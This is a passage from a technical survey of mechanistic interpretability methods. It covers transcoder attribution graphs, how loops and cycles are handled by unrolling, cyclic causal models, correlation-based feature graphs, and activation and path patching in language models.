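Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar chain in a language model at Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, they gave the model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". To draw the graph, they replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate the MLPs using sparsely active features, and compared two kinds of transcoder.

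With per-layer transcoders, each layer has its own features, which write only to that layer's MLP output. The resulting graph contained a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The graph is still acyclic because every feature belongs to a particular layer. It would have a cycle only if someone merged all the Copenhagen features into one node and all the Denmark features into another.

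A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. One such feature can therefore replace a whole chain of features, and in the cross-layer graph the seven-step path collapsed into Copenhagen features in layer 1. This graph has no cycle either, but it doesn't show the reinforcement, because a layer-1 feature reads the stream only at layer 1 and a Denmark feature in a later layer can't strengthen it.

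The average path from input to output had length 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. (The chain of seven is a single path, not an average.) To measure how much influence travels along paths of each length, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights positive and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to one. They then multiply the weights along each path. If A is the matrix of scaled weights, the total influence over all paths is

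$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

In an acyclic graph this series ends at the longest path, but a cycle would make it infinite because each extra trip round the loop counts as another path.

Ameisen and colleagues find the cross-layer graph, with its shorter paths, much easier to interpret because it combines repeated computations without any clustering afterwards. It also reduces the risk of "chain-breaking", where the transcoder misses one feature in a chain and the researcher can't trace the path back any further. However, the graph's causal structure differs from the model's, so its mechanisms may differ too. They write that if the original model does contain the mutual reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the mechanism.

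Per-layer transcoders are also trained approximations, so a chain in their graph doesn't prove that the model has one. One could test for the chain by suppressing the Denmark direction in a middle layer of the original model and checking whether the Copenhagen direction weakens in later layers.

### Groups made by hand

Even a pruned graph of this kind can have hundreds of nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers group these features into one supernode. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. If features in a supernode promote each other, it has an arrow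 to itself, which the simplified diagrams leave out.

Grouping features into boxes can create a cycle even when no signal makes a round trip. Suppose box A contains features a₁ and a₂, box B contains b₁ and b₂, and the only edges are a₁→b₁ and b₂→a₂. The boxes have arrows in both directions, but no signal that leaves A returns to it. A cycle between boxes is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless one also checks the paths inside them.

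Merging layers creates cycles, while merging only token positions does not. If a head has one node for all positions, the layer number still rises along every edge, so no path returns to its start. If each position has one node for all layers, every position has an edge to itself, which is a cycle. Merging arbitrary features from different layers and positions guarantees neither layer order nor position order, so cycles can appear.

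When a box spans several layers, an intervention must again specify which copy to change. Ameisen and colleagues change what the box writes over a chosen range of layers and hold the other MLP outputs in that range at their original values. Nothing inside the range can respond to the change, so the result depends on where the range ends. The "Analytics" features affect the acronym mostly through features in layers 13 and beyond, which respond to the intervention only if they lie outside the range. The researchers therefore expected the effect to shrink as the range approached the final layer. For each box, they used the end layer that gave the largest effect on the output, so the reported effects are upper estimates for this kind of intervention.

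### Generated text and unrolling in time

A language model generating text takes its own output as input, so a graph with one node for "input" and one for "output" has an arrow each way. Giving each position its own nodes removes the cycle. The token that the model produces at position 20 enters as the embedding at position 21, and no edge runs back from 21 to 20. The edge from 20 to 21 goes from the top of the network to the bottom, but it moves forward in the text. Along any path, the position never decreases, and the layer increases whenever the position stays the same. If the model samples tokens from its output distribution, the random draw can have its own node with no incoming edges.

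Unrolling makes the graph larger. GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes per position, so a graph of 100 positions has 15,800 nodes. The number of edges that represent attention between positions grows faster, because 100 positions form 4,950 pairs. Even with only one edge per pair for each of the 144 heads, there are 712,800 of these edges.

Any system that runs in steps can be unrolled by giving each node a separate copy for each step. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) use this method mainly with the brain in mind, where regions send signals back and forth. They start with a graph in which every node has an edge to every node, including itself. They then copy each node once per time step and replace the edge from A to B with edges from A at time t to B at time t + 1. The edge from A to itself becomes edges from each copy of A to the next, which represent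 what A keeps in memory.

Unrolling a graph of three regions and nine edges over 100 time steps produces 303 nodes and 900 edges. Venkatesh and colleagues don't collapse the time steps back together after an analysis, because they want to know both whether and when information about a stimulus travels along an edge. A region may pass it on at one moment but not at the next.

Unrolling also hides repetition. If region A affects region B in the same way at each of 100 steps, the unrolled graph has 100 edges and doesn't mark them as the same mechanism. A search that tests edges one at a time has to test this mechanism 100 times. It may also keep some of the edges and drop others that fall just below its threshold, which would make a steady influence look intermittent.

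### Looped transformers

Some recent models run the same layers several times before they produce a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) contrasts this with having a model write out its reasoning, which lengthens the text the model must process. Looping adds computation without adding tokens, but the unrolled graph still grows with each pass, because a layer that runs 32 times needs 32 nodes at each position.

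Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn. Its calculation is

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Two layers, P, turn the input tokens x into vectors e. A state s starts as random noise, and a core of four layers, R, updates it r times. Two final layers, C, turn the result into probabilities p. If the graph shows R as a single node, that node has an edge to itself. The unrolled graph has a row of r copies of R, with an edge from e to each copy.

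With 32 loops, the model's 8 real layers unroll to 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). At 55 heads per layer, the edge formula for an ordinary transformer gives about 263,000 edges for 8 layers and about 80 million for 132, although the weights are the same. The user can choose the number of loops, r, at run time, so the model has no single unrolled graph.

Other designs loop more of the network. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes Ouro, which always runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, or 192 layers unrolled. *Thinking in Depth, Speaking Directly*, a 2026 paper on spoken dialogue, describes a 28-layer model that runs three of its layers four times, or 37 layers unrolled. Each pass in this model keeps a separate record of earlier tokens for its attention heads, so looping doesn't let a token depend on later ones. Nodes in the unrolled graph of such a model need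 labels for layer, loop and position.

#### Whether the copies do the same thing

If all copies of a layer did the same thing, the graph could show a single copy labelled "repeat 32 times". In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how close four models come to this. They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems and measured the distance between each layer's state and its state in the last loop. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model adapted for looping, the states settled quickly. Different layers settled into different states, so the stream went through the same sequence of states in every loop. Attention patterns settled too. Ouro's states kept drifting, although each layer attended in much the same way in each of the first eight loops.

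A loop that halves a number and adds 1 eventually settles. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Without the halving, it would never settle. Similarly, when the linear part of a model's update is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Be$, that part settles only if all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. Blayney and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue size in the adapted Llama model as 0.48. They also trained small models with this value fixed, using at most 16 loops. At 0.25, the layers kept their roles for up to 128 loops. At 1, the layers drifted, and the model's predictions got worse beyond the number of loops it had trained on.

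Once a loop has settled, its copies have the same activation, but changing one copy can affect the output far more than changing another. If we add 1 to the state of the halving loop when two loops are left, 0.25 of the change remains at the end. When ten loops are left, only about 0.001 remains. A drawing with one copy and a repeat sign could show the activations correctly, but showing the effect of an intervention would also require the number of loops left.

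The unrolled copies of a looped block may do different things before the loop settles. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small transformers to find the node eight steps along a path by running a two-layer block either eight or six times. They supervised only the final answer. When they decoded the state after each loop, they found that the eight-loop model mostly advanced one node per loop on some inputs and two on others. After it reached the answer, further loops left it there.

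To find out what determines the size of a step, the researchers froze the six-loop model's weights, applied a learned linear map to the state after the sixth loop, and then ran one extra loop. A map trained to move the answer one node further did so with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another, trained to move the answer two nodes further, reached 98.2%. So the same weights can carry out different operations, depending on the state that enters them.

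Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence in Ouro, which they had lightly fine-tuned on questions about who holds a letter after a series of handovers. On 256 questions with eight handovers, the model answered none correctly without the learned maps and 251 correctly with them. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads in the fourth loop from a run with the maps into a run without them produced 248 correct answers, while copying patterns from the wrong loop produced none. The fine-tuning and added maps may exaggerate how much the loops differ in ordinary use, but a graph with one node per head for all loops couldn't represent this result.

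### Networks defined by a fixed point

A looped model runs for a set number of steps, whether or not its state has settled. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proposes Attractor Models, which keep going until it has. One part of the network makes an initial guess, and another refines it until a further step would hardly change it. The output comes from the result, which approximately satisfies an equation of the form

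$$z = f(z, x)$$

Here the cycle is part of the definition, because z depends on itself. A computer still finds z in finitely many steps, which one can unroll into an acyclic graph, but that graph describes the solver as much as the network. For example, if f(z, x) = z/2 + x and x = 1, the solution is z = 2. If we stop once another step would change z by less than 0.1, starting from 0 takes four steps and starting from 1.5 takes two. Solving the equation by algebra takes one. The same function of x therefore has three different unrolled graphs, so a claim about "the third step" would be about the solution method.

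For such a network, the equation with a cycle is arguably the better description, but it applies only to networks that reach a solution. Ouro's state keeps drifting, so a fixed-point equation would describe a state the model never enters.

### Causal models with cycles

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. To model setting a variable from outside, we replace its equation with the chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged. Most work assumes an acyclic graph, but the definition doesn't require one. *Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory that allows cycles and shows that many convenient properties of acyclic models then no longer hold in general.

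An acyclic model keeps its single solution under any intervention, because an intervention only removes arrows and so never creates a cycle. An earlier version of the work, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, gives small examples of what can go wrong otherwise. Leaving out the random terms, one of them is

$$x_1 = x_2, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + x_3, \qquad x_3 = -x_1$$

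In the only solution, all three variables are zero. If we set x₃ to 1, the first two equations become x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ + 1, which contradict each other. If we also set x₂ to 1, that replaces the second equation, and the system has a solution again, with all three variables at 1. So whether the system has a solution after we change x₃ depends on what else we change.

A model can also have more than one solution. In another of their examples, the equations are x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² and x₂ = x₁, where e is an outside input. Substituting the second into the first gives x₂² = e², so for e = 3 both variables equal 3 or both equal −3. The equations don't determine which, although a network that ran them step by step from given starting values would follow a single sequence of values.

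A cyclic model can be much smaller than an unrolled graph and can show feedback directly. One can also remove variables from a cyclic model by replacing part of it with a black box. Bongers and colleagues show that this doesn't change the effects of interventions on the rest of the model if the replaced part has a unique output for every input. The equation z = z/2 + x meets this condition because its only solution is z = 2x, which has no cycle. A looped block that always settles at the same point for a given input could become a single node in the same way, but the graph would no longer show how the block reaches that point.

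### Whether accumulation needs a cycle

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post on how to choose between circuits, lists several weaknesses of structural causal models for studying neural networks. One is that cycles, continuous-time dynamics and accumulation in residual streams don't fit the "acyclic, discrete structure" that these models assume. The post recommends causal spaces instead, a framework that defines causal effects on events without first dividing the system into variables. It supports the point with only a reference, and its own experiments patch activations in a toy network.

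This claim is too broad for structural causal models in general, since the models that Bongers and colleagues study may have cycles. It is partly right about acyclic models, which can't represent Copenhagen and Denmark as two variables that act on each other, or a fixed-point equation with z as its own input. Someone who wants to keep such merged variables needs a different kind of model.

Accumulation in the residual stream is not such a case. It may look like one because a program can store the stream in a single variable and update it with the line "r = r + f(r)". The line replaces the old value of r with a new one. Read as an equation, it would require f(r) to be zero. For example, if f(r) = r and the stream holds 1, the program gives 2, while the equation r = r + r is true only when r is 0.

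Numbering the states, as in the unrolled stream, keeps the model acyclic however much the stream has accumulated. Each block adds one equation. In Venkatesh and colleagues' terms, the stream is a node with memory, and numbering replaces its edge to itself with an edge from each state to the next. The same numbering works for a looped model with a fixed number of loops.

Systems that change in continuous time are harder to unroll, because they pass through infinitely many states and an unrolled graph can include only some of them. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and always falls at a rate equal to its current size. After one unit of time, x is about 0.368, but an unrolled graph gives 0.25 with two steps and 0.349 with ten. A cyclic model of the same system can describe where x comes to rest, which is 0, but not how fast it gets there. Unrolling is therefore approximate for brains and for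 networks defined by differential equations. An ordinary transformer has a whole number of layers, so unrolling it requires no such approximation.

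## What does an edge built from correlations show?

A connection in the model's architecture shows only that one component could affect another. The easiest way to look for relationships that appear on real text is to run the model on many prompts, record its activations and join the nodes whose activations vary together.

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity, which Karl Friston discussed in a 2011 review. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between brain regions, functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between their activities, and effective connectivity is the influence one region has on another. *A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous position paper, applies these terms to transformers, where weights give structural edges and correlations between activations give functional ones. Effective edges come from patching, which replaces an activation and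 measures what changes, or from derivatives that approximate the effect of patching.

### Features that fire together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) built a functional graph of GPT-2 Small whose nodes are the 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features in each of twelve layers, nearly 300,000 in all. They ran ten million tokens through the model and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, over six billion pairs in total.

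They used four measures of similarity. Pearson correlation compares the strengths of two activations. The other three treat a feature as simply active or inactive, with a cut-off at 20% of its maximum. Suppose the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 50, and both together on 45:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | tokens with both active, out of tokens with at least one active | 45/105 = 0.43 |
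| Sufficiency | tokens with both active, out of tokens with the earlier one active | 45/100 = 0.45 |
| Necessity | tokens with both active, out of tokens with the later one active | 45/50 = 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.8, this pair has an edge under necessity and none under the other two.

Many of the strongest edges join near-copies of the same feature. A feature for "panic", for example, had a counterpart in each of the first six layers, and each correlated with the next at 0.96 or more. The residual stream probably just carries the feature's direction forward, so these edges show that the feature persists across layers, not that the model computes anything new.

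Balcells and colleagues also looked for logic gates. Two features in one layer each had a necessity of at least 0.999 for a feature in the next layer that represents mentions of Estonia, which they interpreted as an approximate AND gate. But necessity shows only that both earlier features are active whenever the later one is. An AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which necessity doesn't measure.

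To see whether similar features affect each other, they sampled pairs across the whole range of similarity, set the earlier feature to zero, recomputed the next layer's features and measured the average change. More similar pairs had larger effects on average under all four measures, though the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. The test also underestimates some effects, because removing one earlier feature changes nothing if another is enough to activate the later one.

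Some graphs join features within a single layer, where no such effect is possible. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold set for that feature. It then draws edges in both directions between features that are often present together. These edges describe the text, and the paper presents them as the answer to "a corpus question" about which concepts tend to appear together.

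### Features that point the same way

Other methods match features by comparing weights, without running any prompts. The weights of a sparse-autoencoder feature include its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the features of different layers in Google's Gemma 2 one to one, to minimize the squared differences between their weights. They first rescaled the weights by each feature's activation threshold, because stream vectors grow longer with depth. They then used a language model to compare written descriptions of the matched features. The model classified almost none of the pairs in the early layers as having the same meaning, and the share of pairs with the same meaning began to rise only after the tenth layer.

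Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. They compared each feature at the end of a layer with features from three possible sources: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If its closest match by cosine similarity is in the earlier stream and nothing in the other two resembles it, the layer probably passed it on. If only the MLP output has a close match, the MLP probably created it. They linked these matches from layer to layer to form what they call a flow graph.

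They tested the matches in Gemma 2 2B by removing a feature's predecessor from the activations and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest match was much more effective at switching the feature off than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Some of these edges therefore correspond to causal effects.

Matching by direction can miss the steps where a model computes something new. A Copenhagen feature may activate a Denmark feature through an MLP even if their directions are different, in which case the graph has no edge between them. Results with this method are also mixed. Laptev and colleagues found that similar directions were a good sign that features fire together, but Balcells and colleagues tried the same measure on GPT-2 Small and dropped it after unpromising early results.

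### Fitting a whole graph to activations

If A affects B and B affects C, then A and C will usually be correlated too, so a graph of pairwise correlations has more edges than it needs. Structure-learning algorithms try to avoid this by fitting all the edges at once. One of the best known is NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018. *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery*, a guide to using it on attention heads, gives the problem as

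$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2N}\|X - XW\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - n = 0$$

X is a table of activations with N samples as rows and n components as columns, and W holds one weight for each possible edge. The first term measures the error in predicting each component's activation from the others, and the second penalises large weights, which limits the number of edges. The constraint rules out cycles. $W \circ W$ contains the squared weights, and the trace of its exponential adds up contributions from every path that returns to its start. For example, two nodes with edges of weight 1 in both directions give a left-hand side of 1.09, and removing either edge reduces it to zero.

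A low prediction error doesn't establish which way an arrow should point. Suppose B is always twice A. With an arrow from A to B, the algorithm predicts B perfectly and leaves only A's variance unexplained. With the reverse arrow, it leaves B's variance unexplained, which is four times larger. It therefore chooses A → B unless the penalty is large. But if we recorded A in units a quarter the size, its values would be four times as large and the arrow would reverse. The guide calls the result an "information flow graph", but warns that the edges may be only predictive relationships that run through the residual stream.

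In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) applied DAGMA, a later algorithm of the same kind, to GPT-2 Medium. For each of three reasoning datasets, they took 300 prompts and averaged the residual stream at layer 12 over each prompt's tokens. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active on each prompt, and fitted a graph to the 64 most frequently active features. The graphs have between 226 and 260 edges.

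The researchers describe these edges as causal dependencies. To support this, they divide the effect of removing a feature with many outgoing edges by the effect of removing a random feature. This ratio averaged 5.65, compared with 1.03 when they chose both features at random.

However, the score's formula calculates these effects in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the fitted weight on one of its edges is 0.5, removing the feature lowers the predicted value at the other end by 1, regardless of what would happen in GPT-2. The score can therefore show which features matter most in the fitted graph, but not whether the graph matches the network.

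The edges can't be steps of a forward pass either, because all 64 features come from the same state of the stream and none is an input to another. Some of the dependence may come from the autoencoder, which allows exactly 13 active features, so whenever one feature becomes active, another has to become inactive.

### What a graph needs to declare

These graphs differ in so many ways that the number of edges or the presence of a hub means little on its own. *A Path Already Walked* argues that any claim about such a graph needs a set of declarations:

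- **Nodes:** which components the graph includes, such as heads or features.
- **Prompts:** the set of texts that the activations come from.
- **Edge measure:** how a correlation or an effect becomes an edge, including what happens to its sign and direction.
- **Threshold:** how strong a relationship must be to count.
- **Null model:** the random graphs used for comparison, and which properties they share with the real one, such as its layer order and the number of edges at each node.

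The paper has no experiments on transformers, so it can't show how much each item matters in practice, but the studies above give some indication. With two million tokens, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of feature pairs between two neighbouring layers were active together on ten tokens or fewer. With ten million, the figure was 86%. A correlation based on so few tokens may well be a coincidence, so the amount of text affects which edges appear.

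Meherab and colleagues' score depends on the choice of null model. Many of their random features had no outgoing edges, so removing them had almost no effect in the fitted equations, and many of the ratios reached the maximum of 10 that the score allows. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest choosing only random features with outgoing edges. A stricter comparison would also match the number of edges.

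### The chain and the fork

Even when every item in a graph is declared, we may be unable to tell from it whether one feature causes another or both have a common cause. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a chain, A copies X and B copies A, while in a fork, A and B both copy X. In a language model, X might be whether the prompt mentions a certain name, and A and B might be features in layers 3 and 5.

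Both systems produce the same data. All three variables are 0 together half the time and 1 the other half, so A and B are perfectly correlated. More samples won't distinguish the systems, but an intervention will. Suppose X is 0 and we set A to 1. B becomes 1 in the chain but stays at 0 in the fork, where it doesn't depend on A.

Random errors would let us tell the two systems apart. If every copy goes wrong 10% of the time, A and B agree in 90% of cases in the chain and 82% in the fork, while X and B agree in 82% of cases in the chain and 90% in the fork. Algorithms that infer causes from observations often rely on this sort of noise, but the forward pass of a trained network normally has none.

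### Why determinism is a problem

Many causal discovery algorithms look for conditional independence. They leave out the edge between two variables if, once we know certain other variables, knowing one doesn't help us predict the other. This relies on the causal faithfulness assumption (unrelated to circuit faithfulness) that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph. In the noisy chain, for instance, X and B are independent once we know A, because A lies between them.

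Without noise, the assumption fails. In both the chain and the fork, knowing any one of the three variables fixes the other two, so every pair is independent given the third. An algorithm that relies on the assumption would remove all three edges, even though the variables always have the same value. Under the assumption, no acyclic graph can account for both this dependence and the conditional independences.

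*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the forum post on choosing between circuits, generalizes this to claim that "no faithful DAG exists over network activations", because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. It gives no proof, but the claim holds for an ordinary layered network with hidden neurons if we record the input and every neuron.

To see why, suppose an output neuron's value varies. The values of the hidden neurons that feed into it determine its value, so a faithful graph can't join it to anything except those neurons. But each of those neurons' values is also determined by its own inputs, so the graph can't join the output neuron to them either. With no edges, the output neuron would have to be independent of everything else in the network, but it depends on the hidden neurons.

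The claim doesn't hold for every network with residual connections. Suppose the stream starts at X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A neuron computes V = ReLU(X − 1) and its block adds −2V to the stream, so the output is W = X − 2V:

| X | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

V and W are independent once we know X, and the data contain no other independence, so the fork V ← X → W is a faithful graph. But it leaves out the real edge V → W, since setting V to 1 when X is 1 lowers W from 1 to −1. This is arguably worse than having no faithful graph, because an algorithm could return the fork with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

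Researchers rarely record every activation. The unrecorded ones act somewhat like noise, which makes exact independence less common. However, an unrecorded component can also be a common cause of two recorded ones, and many discovery algorithms assume that there are no hidden common causes. NOTEARS optimizes fit instead of testing for independence, but this doesn't solve the problem, because in the chain and the fork it can predict B perfectly from A, from X or from half of each, at the same penalty. As an alternative, the post suggests factored space models, which define independence differently to allow for deterministic variables.

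### Layer order and common causes

In a transformer, we can tell the direction of every edge between layers from layer order, without any statistics. If A is in layer 3 and B is in layer 5, any effect between them within one forward pass must run from A to B.

Layer order doesn't rule out a common cause, though. X also comes first in the fork, and B can still be in a later layer than A. Checking the wiring may not help, because the residual stream connects A to B whether or not B uses that connection.

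We usually control for a common cause by comparing only cases in which it has the same value. In a noisy system, A still varies among those cases, so we can check whether B varies with it. In the deterministic fork, fixing X also fixes A, so the recorded runs never contain the case we need, with X at 0 and A at 1. We have to create it by overwriting A. If X is only one property of a prompt, A may still vary when X is fixed, but so may other properties that affect both A and B. If we fix the whole prompt, every activation has a single value, so we again have to overwrite A to see whether B changes.

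Changing the input can't create that case either. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) studied small networks that classify points in the plane by quadrant. Bleher suppressed a neuron by moving the input until the neuron switched off, then drew an edge from it to every other neuron whose activation changed enough to pass a statistical test.

In one network that Bleher built by hand, two first-layer neurons output x and y when these are positive, and a second-layer neuron outputs their sum when both are positive. At the point (2, 1), the three activations are 2, 1 and 3. Moving the point to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the sum to 2, but it also lowers the first-layer activations to 1.5 and 0.5. The graph therefore has edges from the second-layer neuron back to both first-layer neurons, even though overwriting the second-layer neuron with a 2 would have left the first-layer activations unchanged.

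For each quadrant, this network's graph has ten edges. Four run forward along real connections, two join neurons in the same layer and four run backward. The graph also has cycles, such as one from a first-layer neuron to the sum and back, although no signal travels that path. An edge here means that two activations change together as the input changes. The forward edges agree fairly well with methods that intervene on activations or estimate the effect of doing so. In 26 of 32 comparisons, those methods kept every forward edge that Bleher found.

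Bleher's full method also covers groups of neurons and produces a directed simplicial complex. A directed edge joins two neurons, and a directed triangle joins a pair of neurons to a third that changes when Bleher suppresses the pair together. The method considers a triangle only if the graph already has all three of its edges, so it can miss a joint effect. For example, the second-layer neuron above combines x and y much like an AND gate, but suppressing one first-layer neuron leaves the other unchanged, so no edge joins them and the method never tests them together.

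Untrained networks are a useful null model. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve complexes from randomly initialised networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. A large complex therefore isn't evidence that training produced its structure.

### What correlations are good for

Correlations take much less computation than interventions. Balcells and colleagues compared six billion pairs of features using one set of ten million tokens. For the ablation test, they had to remove features one at a time, because removing several together could mix up their effects. They therefore tested only about 1,100 pairs per measure, sampling ten from each range of similarity for each pair of neighbouring layers. The correlation graph also summarises behaviour over a large body of text, whereas many circuits describe behaviour on a narrow set of prompts.

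Some uses of a correlation edge, such as finding inaccurate feature descriptions, don't require either feature to affect the other. Balcells and colleagues found two features with a correlation of 0.99 but very different automatic descriptions. One was described as being about padding and cushioning, the other about objects with flat surfaces. When they checked the text, they found that the first feature actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads", so its description was wrong.

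Correlations can also suggest which interventions to try. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does this with attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the output on a prompt. It connects neurons that score highly on the same prompts, across millions of prompts, and uses a clustering algorithm to find groups. It then tests the groups by intervening on their neurons, using prompts that were not used to find them. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

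This kind of search will miss some real effects. If raising A raises B on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the overall correlation may be zero even though A always affects B. The neuron groups also leave many prompts unexplained, possibly because the model spreads those computations over too many neurons, or because the search didn't find the right groups.

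## What does an edge measured by intervention show?

When two components vary together only because of a common cause, overwriting one leaves the other unchanged. Researchers can run this test on any part of a network, because they can pause a forward pass, change a value and let the rest of the calculation continue. They learn how much the output depends on that part under the conditions of the test.

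### Total, direct and indirect effects

A forward pass fits the definition of a structural causal model, with one equation per activation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of a network with two hidden layers, A and B, between the input X and the output Y:

$$A = f_1(X), \qquad B = f_2(A), \qquad Y = f_3(B)$$

Once we fix the prompt and the intervention, every activation has exactly one value, so only the choice of input is random. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention, unlike a doctor, who can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

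In the two-block example, the stream starts at x = 1, f adds 1, and g subtracts half of the resulting 2, so the output is 1. Suppose we replace f's output with 0. The result depends on which readers receive the replacement:

| Who receives 0 from f | x + f + g | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| g and the output | 1 + 0 − 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| the output only | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | −1 |
| g only | 1 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

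The first row gives the total effect of the replacement, the second its direct effect and the third its indirect effect through g. To measure the direct and indirect effects separately, we must give each node that reads f's output its own copy, since f has only one equation and therefore one value. The two effects add up to the total here because the network is linear. Conmy and colleagues point out that whether an effect counts as direct depends on the choice of nodes. If we merged g into the output node, the whole effect of −0.5 would be direct.

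A node can therefore look weak while its edges are strong. If g subtracted everything it read instead of half, cutting f everywhere would leave the output at 0, its normal value in that network. But cutting only the edge from f to the output would lower the output by 1, and cutting only the edge from f to g would raise it by 1. The four-layer model whose later heads erase most of an early head's output is close to this case. A search that began by discarding weak nodes could lose both edges. A strong node can also have only weak edges. If a node has a hundred outgoing edges that each raise the output by 0.01, a search that drops every edge below 0.05 would remove them all, although together they add 1.

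### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second run of the model. It needs a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, the corrupted prompt might have a different name in place of the second "John". The usual procedure is:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
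2. Run the clean prompt and record a score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's output with its stored value, and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Compare the two scores.

This is noising, and it measures the total effect of the replacement. Denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run instead. Asiaee expresses the result as the share of the clean score that the patch recovers,

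$$\Delta = \frac{s_{\mathrm{patch}} - s_{\mathrm{corr}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - s_{\mathrm{corr}}}$$

and clips it to lie between 0 and 1.

The two directions can give different results. This happens in the version of the example where g is ReLU(r − 1.5), if the corrupted input is 0. In the clean run, g receives 2 and adds 0.5 to the output, so replacing f's contribution to g with 0 lowers the output by 0.5. In the corrupted run, replacing f's contribution to g with 1 changes nothing, because g outputs 0 unless both x and f contribute.

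*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to measure an effect along a chosen route. The method first stores the activations from the clean and corrupted prompts. It then runs the model on the clean prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their clean values, and records the receiver's value. A final run on the clean prompt replaces only the receiver's value with the recorded one. The resulting change in score is the sender's effect through that receiver.

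However, the procedure recomputes the MLPs, so an effect that travels from one head to another through an MLP still counts as direct. If f is a head and g is an MLP, the procedure gives f a direct effect of −0.5 on the output. If g is also a head, the procedure holds g fixed and gives −1.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They copy shared parts of the graph until every path from the input has its own copy of the input. For the two-block example, this gives

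$$\text{output} = x_0 + f(x_1) + g(x_2 + f(x_3))$$

A hypothesis is a list of important paths. These paths receive the clean input, and all others receive the corrupted one. The average unexplained effect is the average distance between the resulting output and the model's output on the clean input. The proportion explained is one minus the ratio of the average unexplained effect to the effect of corrupting every path.

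With 0 as the corrupted input, corrupting every path changes the output from 1 to 0. If we claim only x → f → g → output is unimportant, we set $x_3$ to 0 and get 1.5, so the hypothesis explains 50% of the effect. If we claim only the direct path from x matters, we get 1 and explain 100%, even though f has a direct effect of −1. The other three paths contribute 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats such sets of paths as unimportant.

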